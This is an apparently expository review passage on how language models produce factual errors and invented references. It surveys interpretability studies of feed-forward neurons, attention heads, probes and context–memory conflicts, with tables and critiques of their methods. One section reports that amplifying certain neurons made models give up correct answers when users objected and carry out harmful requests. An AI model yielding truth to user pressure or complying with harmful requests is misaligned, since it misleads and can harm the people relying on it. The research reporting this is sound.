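1. At "ado", the last token of the subject, feed-forward layers in the lower half of the network add facts about fado to the residual stream, such as Lisbon, guitars and Portugal. Researchers call this step enrichment.
2. At " of", the residual stream comes to encode what the sentence asks for, which is a country.
3. In higher layers, attention heads at " of" fetch the matching fact from the position of "ado", and the logit of "Portugal" rises. This step is called extraction.

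If the model learned little about the genre during training, its feed-forward layers still add something at the token "ado". They may add information that fits music genres in general, and the model then continues with a plausible country.

### Missing knowledge and wrong selection

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, used this account to sort errors. They gave three models tens of thousands of short prompts that each had one correct answer, and applied the logit lens to the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. If $m_\ell$ is that output in layer $\ell$ and $u_o$ the output vector of the correct answer $o$, then

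$$I_\ell(o) = u_o \cdot \mathrm{norm}(m_\ell)$$

measures how strongly the layer favours the correct answer. When the answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, the team took the knowledge to be present and blamed extraction for the error. Otherwise they blamed enrichment.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors from missing knowledge | Errors from wrong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
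| Llama-2 (7B) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The threshold is generous enough that a token ranked at random in each of 32 layers would reach the top 1% at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or more than a quarter, if the layers were independent. Some errors in the last column may therefore involve facts the model never learned. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J lacks general knowledge, but Pythia answered slightly fewer questions correctly and has nearly the opposite split in the table. The difference may come partly from the method, because the logit lens works badly on GPT-Neo, a close relative of GPT-J.

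Patching gave some support to the distinction. The team added random noise to the subject's input vectors, kept the cases in which the noise shifted the model towards the correct answer, and patched single components between the two runs. For errors they had classed as missing knowledge, the largest effects came from lower feed-forward layers at the subject. For selection errors, they came from upper attention layers at the last position. However, random noise cannot supply a fact that the model lacks, and the score compares the correct answer with the wrong one, so it also improves when the wrong answer loses support. The test is therefore better evidence of where the wrong answer came from than of why the model failed to produce the correct one.

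The two groups also differed in external measures. With noise added, models kept their wrong answer 86% of the time when knowledge was missing and 45% of the time when selection had failed. In selection errors, the subject was more strongly associated with both the right and the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues write that models were less certain when knowledge was missing, but their averages show slightly greater uncertainty for selection errors (an entropy of 4.76 against 4.54). A user could not tell the two failures apart from the spread of the probabilities.

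This work is dated because it covers models of six to seven billion parameters completing single sentences. Its claim that feed-forward layers matter for factual errors has held up in newer and larger models, where researchers can predict false answers from the activity of a few feed-forward neurons. Its division by depth has held up less well. In Qwen2.5-32B, neurons that accompany wrong DOIs are mostly in the first third of the layers, while those that accompany wrong titles and years are most common in the last third.

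### 108,000 references from memory

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) identified those neurons in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine open models, without web search, for papers on 50 computer science topics. Each request specified one of eight citation styles and asked for 5, 10 or 15 references, for a total of 12,000 references per model. The team checked every field against the OpenAlex database and used GPT-5.4-mini to check doubtful cases by searching the web. Two experts agreed with 93% of the verdicts in a sample of 200.

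The table gives the percentage of correct entries for six of the models when the request was for 15 references:

| Model | Title | Year | Venue | Authors | DOI | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 29.1 | 27.4 | 23.0 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40.2 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 13.1 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32.5 | 34.0 | 26.6 | 10.3 | 17.7 | 2.3 |
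| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 34.4 | 33.8 | 25.9 | 9.1 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 34.1 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 10.9 | 21.5 | 12.5 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

The author field was the least accurate in all nine models, whatever the number of references. One likely reason is that it holds several facts. If a model got each name right 75% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six names in a list right only 18% of the time ($0.75^6$).

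Average accuracy fell when models were asked for more references. Title accuracy in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base was 57.1% when it was asked for five references and 32.5% when asked for 15. Across models, the first two references in a reply were more accurate than the rest, and accuracy stayed low from the third onwards. One would expect this if models list the most familiar papers first and then run out of them.

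Training a model to reason step by step did not help. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B, a Qwen model retrained on a larger model's reasoning, did worse in every field than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Instruction tuning made little difference, as the two Qwen3 rows show. Citation style also made little difference, but this was a weak test because every reply used the same five labelled fields.

### How often a fact occurred in training

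Famous papers appear in thousands of reference lists, so their details occur far more often in the training data than the details of obscure papers. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used citation count as a proxy for this frequency. Niimi had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched no real paper.

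For references to real papers, Niimi measured how similar the generated text was to the true entry, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count ($r = 0.75$). The fitted line for a paper with $c$ citations is

$$\text{similarity} = 0.129 + 0.088\,\ln c ,$$

so each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2. The line gives 0.33 for ten citations, 0.74 for 1,000 and 0.94 for 10,000.

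Niimi concludes that the model reproduces papers almost word for word once they have more than about 1,000 citations, but the data support only a looser statement. The threshold of 1,248 is the lowest citation count among the near-perfect entries, and the model still made errors on some papers above it, giving the wrong first author for one with 3,143 citations and the wrong journal for one with 12,218. The sample is small, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how often each paper occurred in the training data.

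*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), an extended version of the study, compared the accuracy of different fields in the 68 partly correct references. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation counts rose, but accuracy for co-authors and journals stayed close to zero until about 1,000 citations. People mention titles and first authors in ordinary text, while complete author lists rarely appear outside bibliographies, which would explain why titles and first authors improved first.

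Accuracy on the year had no relation to citations ($r = 0.04$). Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year in which the topic was popular, but a simpler explanation is that it copied the year from its prompt. The prompt included a request for recent papers and a sample entry dated 2023, and all four faulty references in Niimi's table of errors are dated 2023. If the model did copy the year, the error is only weak evidence about memory.

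Frequent exposure can also cause errors when two records resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 produced a reference with most of the right authors but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title, as if the paper were a survey. The model had clearly stored a lot about these papers, so this looks more like a selection error than missing knowledge.

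Invented references in published papers contain the same mixture of common pieces. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared the author names in apparently invented references with those of real researchers. The names were 22% less likely than usual to match a real researcher. Those that did match belonged to researchers with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A name that occurs often in the training data is a likely guess when the model has not learned who wrote a paper.

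The extreme case of a poorly learned fact is one that appeared only once in training, such as a private person's birthday. Whether a model guesses or declines when its memory is weak depends on a further check. This check can fail even for a famous name, as when a model credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write.

### Authors, DOIs and the tokenizer

A DOI is a string of digits and letters that a tokenizer splits into irregular pieces, as it does a UUID. If this splitting were the main cause of wrong references, DOIs should be the part of a reference most often wrong in every study, but studies disagree on whether they are.

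Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash write BibTeX entries for 931 papers, with web search available. Author names were among the most accurate fields, at 91.1%, and DOIs were among the least accurate, at 75.5%. But Chen and colleagues found that author names were the least accurate field in every model.

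Much of the disagreement comes from the design of the tests. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the models the title and first author of each paper, then checked only the first author's surname. When they required every surname to match, accuracy fell to 79.6%, close to the figure for DOIs. Most of the DOI errors were omissions, with the models leaving out 16.0% of the DOIs and giving a wrong or partly wrong one in only about 8.5% of cases.

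The check by Chen and colleagues may overstate the accuracy of DOIs. It begins by looking up the generated DOI. If the model invents a DOI that belongs to another paper, the database returns that paper, and the DOI matches even though the title and authors do not. Many preprint DOIs contain sequential numbers, so an invented one often exists. This could explain why Qwen2.5-32B apparently got more DOIs right than titles, although the later web search may have caught some of these cases.

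Neither ranking is therefore a good test of the tokenizer, and comparisons within a single field are more useful. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B use the same tokenizer, but their DOI accuracy was 20.0% and 53.5%. In the tests with web search, DOI accuracy was 90.0% for highly cited papers, 73.0% for little-cited ones and 52.2% for papers too new for the training data. Irregular pieces may make each DOI harder to learn, but the tokenizer splits all these DOIs by the same rules, so it cannot account for differences this large. None of these studies trained two models that differ only in how they split identifiers, which would test the tokenizer's effect directly.

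Web search also changes where an error can begin, because the model can find the details on a web page and attention only has to copy them. Even so, only 50.9% of the entries had every field right. Rao and Callison-Burch then used an ordinary program to fetch the official record for each paper and had the models revise their entries against it, which raised the share to 78.3%.

### Predicting a wrong field from the model's vectors

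To look for the errors inside a model, Chen and colleagues fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B, with tags around each field. They trained a separate probe for each field to detect errors from the vectors at that field's tokens. No topic appeared in both the training and the test data.

The researchers measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong entry a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached 0.81 to 0.92 within their own field, but only 0.46 to 0.59 when applied to a different one. The researchers conclude that the model encodes errors in each field separately.

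The probes may simply have learned which words tend to be wrong, since they were given the vectors of words the model had already written. If references dated 2023 are often false, a probe can do well on years by recognising "2023", though this would not help with authors. The layer results for years fit this explanation. The AUC was highest, at 0.83, in layer 2 of 64, where a vector contains little more than the token and its neighbours, and fell to 0.79 by layer 62. For authors, the AUC rose from a low of 0.89 in layer 8 to 0.935 in layer 46. This small rise is better evidence that the middle layers add information about whether the names are right.

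Probes for Mistral-Small-24B also worked within each field, but they transferred noticeably better between fields. The strict separation may therefore be peculiar to Qwen.

### Amplifying and suppressing the neurons

A probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects, so Chen and colleagues also changed individual neurons. They first scored each feed-forward neuron by dividing the length of the vector it adds by the length of the vector its whole layer adds. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.3 in a layer that adds one of length 6 scores 0.05. The score ignores direction, so it indicates how active a neuron is but not which tokens it favours.

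Qwen2.5-32B has 1,769,472 such neurons. For each field, the researchers trained a classifier to predict errors from as few of the scores as possible. They repeated this on 20 random half-samples and kept the neurons that the classifier chose in more than 60% of the runs and whose activity was associated with errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

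They then had the model write new references while they multiplied the output of one field's neurons by a constant. The table gives the percentage of correct entries in that same field:

| Field | Unchanged | Multiplied by 4 | Halved | Switched off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 4.7 | 76.5 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 8.5 | 24.2 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 27.7 | 44.3 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
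| Venue | 41.2 | 31.6 | 41.1 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 38.1 | 57.3 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Amplifying these neurons lowered accuracy in every field, so they can affect recall, but it also pushed them well beyond their normal range. Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%. That looks like a general failure to recall papers, even though 99% of the outputs in the amplified runs kept the required format.

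Switching the neurons off is the more informative test, because it should repair errors if the neurons cause them. Chen and colleagues describe an improvement across fields, but their figures show a clear gain only for titles and authors. DOIs hardly changed, and years and venues got worse. Each condition covered about 100 references (ten topics, two styles and five references per request), so a gain of six percentage points is about six references.

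The control experiment adds to the doubt. Switching off equal numbers of random neurons, at most about one in 8,000, lowered title accuracy by 16 points. If such a small random change can move accuracy that much, a gain of six points could also be chance. The team, however, treats the gap between the chosen and the random neurons as support for its claim.

Changing the neurons for one field also affected other fields. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons, and slightly lowered year accuracy. Amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold raised author accuracy to 23.7%. These neurons seem to influence how the model recalls references in general, and the evidence that any are specific to one field is poor.

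If the gains for titles and authors are real, the model must already have had some support for the correct name in those cases, but a stronger association outweighed it. Switching off a neuron cannot insert a name that the model never learned.

### Neurons that accompany false answers in general

Chen and colleagues took their neuron score from earlier work. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had also used that score to look for neurons that accompany false answers of any kind. Gao and colleagues asked six models each trivia question ten times at a temperature of 1. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, without ever declining to answer. This selection excludes errors caused by an unlucky draw during sampling.

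A sparse classifier then selected fewer than 0.04% of the neurons in each model. It detected false answers with 70 to 84% accuracy on new trivia questions and 66 to 76% on biomedical questions, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers built on the same number of random neurons reached 56 to 68% on the trivia questions, so information about errors is spread widely through the network, and the selected neurons carry more of it.

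Results varied more for questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. Accuracy was 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B but 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing.

A detector of false answers may transfer between subjects and still fail between formats. This could explain why a general signal worked on both trivia and biomedical questions, even though probes trained on one citation field failed on others. The trivia and biomedical questions all ask for short answers of a similar kind, while a year, a list of names and a DOI have little in common as text. The two studies also tested different things, because Chen and colleagues trained their probes on whole internal vectors and Gao and colleagues trained theirs on neuron scores.

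When Gao and colleagues amplified the selected neurons, models more often accepted false premises, followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and carried out harmful requests. They call this over-compliance and suggest that the neurons lead models to give an answer at the expense of its truth. These tests measured compliance, so they do not show that suppressing the neurons makes answers more accurate. Gao and colleagues also say that simple suppression is not enough for effective control.

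The study is more convincing on where the neurons come from. Gao and colleagues applied classifiers from the instruction-tuned models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers still distinguished true from false answers well above chance, with an AUC above 0.86 on trivia for the Mistral models. In most models, tuning had also changed the selected neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. The signal therefore arises in pretraining, and tuning mostly leaves it in place. This agrees with the Qwen3 comparison, in which the base and tuned models made similar numbers of citation errors.

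Gao and colleagues attribute the neurons to the training objective. Next-token prediction rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true, so a model must learn to produce a name where one belongs, even if it has not learned the right one.

### How often current models invent references

Models invent references at very different rates. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 references from ten commercial models against three databases. The share that matched no real work ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are somewhat too high, because a web search showed that 8 of 75 references counted as invented were real.

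The rate was not always lower in newer models. It fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the models gave any references in 3,030 replies to questions that did not ask for them. When at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. This fits the link with training frequency, since different models are likely to learn the same well-known papers but guess differently about obscure ones.

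The newest models appear to invent references very rarely, according to a study by Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague. The Russian journalist Губайловский describes the study in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more", November 2026). The researchers took 50 widely cited quirks of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically disappeared, after an average of 16 months.

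Audits of published papers show the opposite trend. Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Some references never match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the increase over the level before chatbots became common. By August 2025 this excess had reached the following shares of all references:

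| Collection | Estimated share of invented references |
|---|---|
| SSRN (social science preprints) | 1.91% |
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science preprints) | 0.39% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted a model's list without checking every item. Peer review removed few of the invented references. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85% of them were still in the journal version.

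Smaller checks by hand confirm the upward trend. Denny and colleagues counted a reference as invented only if repeated searches found no matching publication and some of its details were demonstrably false. At one computing education conference, they found three invented references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, and the 17 appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers. They also cite an audit of three language processing conferences, where the number of papers with invented references rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

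The number of invented references in print can rise even while each new model invents fewer. Papers published in 2025 and early 2026 contain the output of models that were available months earlier, and many authors use cheaper or older models than the best ones. The number an audit finds also depends on how many people use chatbots to find references and how carefully they check the results. The audits end too early to show whether the improvement in late 2026 has reached published papers.

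## When the prompt says one thing and memory another

If a document in the prompt gives a drug's dose as 10 mg but most of the training data gave it as 100 mg, the model has support for both answers. Attention can bring in 10 mg from the document, while stored knowledge can supply 100 mg, and the model usually gives the answer with the higher logit. In small models, researchers have found single attention heads that can change which answer the model gives. Studies of realistic documents mostly find that unfaithful answers resemble the documents less, but they differ on whether feed-forward layers cause these answers.

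### A false capital for Poland

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) deliberately created this conflict in models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families. For example, they told a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital of Poland. The model could answer "London" from the context or "Warsaw" from memory. They paired every country with the capitals of the others, which gave 62,992 prompts.

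Pythia's training data is public, so the team could count how often each name occurred in it. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave its real capital instead of the false one in the prompt. Models were also more likely to repeat a false capital if it was rare in the data, such as Palikir, than if it was common, such as Beijing, perhaps because Beijing is strongly associated with China. Larger models relied on memory more, starting with the countries that the training data mentioned most.

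To find the responsible heads, the researchers measured how much each one contributed to the two logits. If head $h$ adds the vector $o_h$, and $u$ is a city's output vector, then

$$\Delta_h = (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})\cdot o_h$$

measures how much the head favours the answer in the context. A head that adds 0.5 to the logit of "London" and 2.5 to that of "Warsaw" scores −2. The team called heads with consistently negative scores memory heads and those with positive scores in-context heads.

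Unmodified, Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital in 26% of cases and the real one in 43%. When the researchers multiplied the value vectors of one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7, the figures became 86.2% and 4%, and the influence of the country's frequency disappeared. A negative multiplier doesn't just switch the head off, but makes it subtract from "Warsaw" what it would normally add. The result therefore shows that this head can control the answer, but not that it normally does.

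Pushing the model towards memory was harder. Amplifying the same head raised the share of answers giving the real capital to only 50%. The researchers suggest that changing attention may not be enough because feed-forward layers hold the facts.

The head mostly promoted geographical words and was not a general switch between context and memory. When the team applied the same multiplier to questions from other fields, such as which company developed a computer chip, answers from context and answers from memory both became rarer, and invalid answers became more common.

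### The iPhone, developed by Google

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covered a wider range of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. Attention blocks contributed more than feed-forward blocks to the lead "Google" had over "Apple". The most active heads all attended to "Google" in the first sentence, even those that favoured "Apple". The heads favouring "Apple" mainly lowered the logit of "Google", so they suppressed copying more than they recalled a fact.

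Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement. A replication by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, tested this and found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. In nearly half the cases, the memorized fact may have competed only weakly with the false statement. The main findings still held for GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B after the team removed the faulty prompts.

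These results held less well for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which one head strongly favoured the false answer but many heads supported the true one. Dotsinski and colleagues also found that adjusting the heads identified in the original study had no useful effect on topics that were rare in that study's data. More than half of the prompts concerned vehicles or electronics, and some contained the true answer, as a question about who makes the "Apple A5" chip would.

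When the second sentence was rephrased as a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the logit of the false answer fell markedly, so some of the 96% probably came from induction heads continuing a repeated sentence. Both experiments are best read as early demonstrations that attention heads can favour either the prompt or memory. Which heads do so depends on the model, the subject and the phrasing.

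### ReDeEP: scoring the use of retrieved documents

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) asked in *ReDeEP* why a model still contradicts accurate, relevant documents. They used answers to questions, summaries and other texts in which human annotators had marked the hallucinations, and calculated two scores from the internal vectors of Llama-2-7B-chat.

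The external context score measures the use of the documents. For each head and each token of the answer, it takes the 10% of document tokens with the most attention weight and averages their last-layer vectors into a vector $e$. It then compares $e$ with the last-layer vector $x$ of the answer token:

$$E = \frac{e\cdot x}{\|e\|\,\|x\|}.$$

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the prediction. It applies the logit lens just before and just after the block and calculates the distance between the two probability distributions:

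$$P_\ell = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q_{\text{before}}\,\|\,q_{\text{after}}\big).$$

This distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the distributions are identical. If a block changed the probabilities of "10" and "100" from 70% and 30% to 30% and 70%, the distance would be about 0.12 bits.

The average context score was higher in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. The heads with the largest gaps tended to be copying heads, whose weights reproduce the tokens they attend to. Late feed-forward blocks changed the prediction more in hallucinated answers. Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that these blocks add too much stored knowledge, while the model loses information that the copying heads had retrieved. They consider this loss more common than attention to the wrong passage.

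As a detector, ReDeEP adds up the knowledge scores of the selected blocks and subtracts the context scores of the selected heads. The table compares the better of its two versions with the best competing method on two sets of answers, using AUC:

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best other | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
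| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The team also added noise to the copying heads' attention or amplified the late feed-forward blocks. Either change lowered the probability of truthful answers more than the same change to other components did. As with ablation, this shows only that the components matter for correct answers. To correct false answers, the team built AARF, which strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late feed-forward blocks whenever the detection score passes a threshold. The team used GPT-4o to compare the resulting answers with those of the unmodified model, and the comparison showed some improvement. Because AARF changes both kinds of component together, this result cannot show which kind caused the errors.

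The scores are also less specific than their names suggest. By the last layer, a model has nearly settled on its next token, and a token that contradicts the documents will usually resemble them less, whatever caused the error. That would explain why 98% of heads show the same gap. The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction, but these layers do more than recall facts, so a large change doesn't necessarily come from memory.

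### The right dose with the wrong source

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about feed-forward layers. They studied reports in which a model cites a numbered source after each statement. In their example, a model correctly writes that the standard dose is 100 mg but cites source 2, which gives 10 mg, instead of source 1.

The team had Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B write reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger Llama model judged whether each cited document supported the statement. At the digit of each citation, they measured four things:

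- how closely the citation's vector resembled the document text that the heads attended to;
- how much attention went to the first token of the prompt;
- the length of the vector that each feed-forward block added;
- the angle between the vectors that the attention and feed-forward blocks added.

Feed-forward blocks added longer vectors at correct citations than at wrong ones. Dassen and colleagues infer that a model uses stored knowledge to confirm what it has read, so strong feed-forward activity helps. They see this as evidence against the view in *ReDeEP* that models hallucinate because they rely too much on memory.

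The two findings can both be true, because ReDeEP's score covers whole answers and depends on how much the predicted words change, while FACTUM's covers a single digit and ignores which words the added vector favours. The source numbering exists only in the prompt, so a model cannot have learned in training that a statement belongs to source 1. Strong feed-forward activity at that digit is therefore poor evidence of recall, whether helpful or harmful.

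FACTUM's result for the first token also differs from earlier work. More attention to that token accompanied correct citations, whereas Wu and colleagues had found that retrieval heads put most of their weight on it when a model invented an answer. The two studies measured different heads, so it is too early to draw a general rule.

To compare the scores as detectors, the team trained three types of classifier on each set. The ranges below show their AUC, next to that of perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the model rated its own output:

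| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| FACTUM | 0.68–0.72 | 0.69–0.74 |
| ReDeEP's two scores | 0.59–0.67 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.67 |

On the larger model, ReDeEP's scores did worse than perplexity, so they did not transfer well to this task. FACTUM did better but is far from reliable. Only about a third of the citations that the best classifier flagged in the larger model were wrong.

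Dassen and colleagues also report that the attention and feed-forward vectors point in similar directions at correct citations in the smaller model but not in the larger one. The evidence for this difference between the models is thin. In the larger model, the pattern was reversed for only one of the three classifiers, each of which used its own set of features. The data included 93 wrong citations from one model and 107 from the other, and the team did not change any internal vectors to test for causes.

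### Graphs and tables written out as text

A database can store facts as a graph, in which links connect items such as films and directors. To give a graph to a language model, developers write each link as a short line, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-chat 5,000 questions about films, each with about 20 such lines that always included the answer.

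They again used two scores, shortcut reliance and semantic alignment. Shortcut reliance is the share of attention that goes to the shortest path between the question and the correct answer, minus the share that goes to everything else. If 85% goes to the path, the score is 0.70. Semantic alignment compares the answer tokens' vectors near the end of the network with the vectors of the relevant lines. Hallucinated answers had slightly higher shortcut reliance and lower alignment. The researchers conclude that attention concentrates on shortcuts while feed-forward layers don't incorporate the evidence and rely on memory instead.

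They then split the answers at the median of each score and repeated the test with questions that require two links and with tables. The last three columns give the share of hallucinated answers:

| Shortcut reliance | Alignment | One link | Two links | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
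| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

These figures only partly support the conclusion. On two-link questions, high shortcut reliance was associated with more errors. On one-link questions, the most errors occurred when both scores were low. This makes sense because the "shortcut" for a one-link question is the line that states the answer, which a model ought to attend to. The high and low groups also hardly differed on one-link questions, with about 88% and 85% of attention on the path. On tables, the model was wrong more than 80% of the time regardless of the scores.

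Li and colleagues describe alignment as the more stable signal, but for two-link questions shortcut reliance separated good answers from bad ones more clearly. They blame feed-forward layers, but this is an interpretation. Attention also contributes to the vectors near the end of the network, so low alignment could come from either kind of block. They call their analysis observational.

It found that false answers came with slightly too much attention to a small part of the context, whereas *ReDeEP* found that nearly every head used the context too little. A classifier that combined the two new scores reached an AUC of 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B. However, both scores, as the paper defines them, require the correct answer, because the path leads to it. A detector for real use would have to find the relevant lines some other way.

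### Memorised fragments and altered riddles

Memory can also override a prompt when only part of the wording is familiar. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, trace such errors to subsequences, sets of tokens that occur in the same order in a text but not necessarily next to each other. They measure the association between a fragment $s$ of the prompt and a piece $o$ of the output as

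$$\Psi(o,s) = \log\frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)},$$

which is positive if the fragment makes the output more likely. If the fragments act independently, their effects add up:

$$\log P(o \mid \text{prompt}) = \log P(o) + \sum_s \Psi(o,s).$$

A false answer wins when its associations outweigh those of the correct one.

A well-known riddle illustrates the sum. A man dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon exclaims, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. Now change the riddle so that it says outright that the surgeon is the boy's father. The correct answer is "father", but most of the text still matches the original. Suppose the familiar fragments make "mother" 200 times as likely as usual, while the new clause makes "father" 30 times as likely:

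| Answer | Supporting fragment | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| mother | surgeon … can't operate … my son | ln 200 ≈ 5.3 |
| father | surgeon … is the boy's father | ln 30 ≈ 3.4 |

If both words are otherwise equally common, "mother" is still almost seven times as probable as "father". The model has the decisive clause in its context, and attention may retrieve it, but the older association is stronger. The fragments are not actually independent, since the new clause changes the meaning of the whole riddle. A longer fragment that includes both the clause and the boy's injury could capture this, but it would rarely have appeared in training data.

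The paper gives a reason why rare fragments lose. In a simplified model of training, the strength of the learning signal for a fragment has an upper limit proportional to

$$P(s)\cdot\big|\,\text{model's probability of } o - \text{true probability of } o\,\big| .$$

For a fragment that appears in one text out of 1,000, with an error of 0.05, frequency times error is $5\times10^{-5}$. For a fragment that appears in one text out of a million, with an error of 0.9, it is $9\times10^{-7}$. Training can therefore correct the common fragment more than 50 times as strongly, although the model is already nearly right about it.

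Sun, Gai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without web search, to summarise a preprint from a link. The model described "Adam", a famous paper on training neural networks, although the link led elsewhere. Using a search algorithm, they traced the error to a fragment containing little more than the general form of the link and the digits "1410", which the tokenizer splits into "141" and "0". GPT-4o still named "Adam" when they surrounded this fragment with random words and a different ending. The real "Adam" paper's identifier starts with 1412, so the two links probably share the token "141".

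The team ran the same search on false answers from Llama-70B and OLMo-7B. When they kept the half of each prompt that the algorithm had selected and filled the rest with other text, the same false statement came back in 46.5% of cases for Llama-70B and 42.5% for OLMo-7B. The best standard methods for finding influential words reached 19.8% and 27.5%, though they were not optimised for this measure. OLMo's training data is public, and how reliably a fragment triggered a false answer correlated with how often the two occurred together in that data ($r = 0.72$). This is good evidence that the associations come from training, but it does not identify the layer where the wrong association overrides the right one.

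These models are well behind the current frontier, and the study did not test altered riddles systematically, so it does not show whether the best models of late 2026 still answer such riddles from memory. Models that reason before answering have more chance to detect a changed clause. A fair test would need new alterations, because a model can memorise the answer to an altered riddle once that riddle has spread online.

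### Competing attractors and missing ones

Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, describe stored facts as attractors, which are regions that the model's internal vectors move towards during processing. A conflict occurs when the context pulls the vector away from a stored fact's region, whereas ignorance means the fact has no region. The output can look equally confident in both cases.

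They tested this with facts they controlled completely. They taught Qwen2.5-3B five-digit codes for 1,600 invented entities by training small additions to selected parts of the model. If every training example had the same wording, the model recalled a code only in response to that wording, and a conflicting code in the prompt always won. Training with 53 wordings gave very different results, depending on which part the researchers had trained:

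| Part trained | Recalled the stored code | Read a code from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 12% | 95% |
| Values | 53% | 53% |
| Feed-forward layers | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | 0% |

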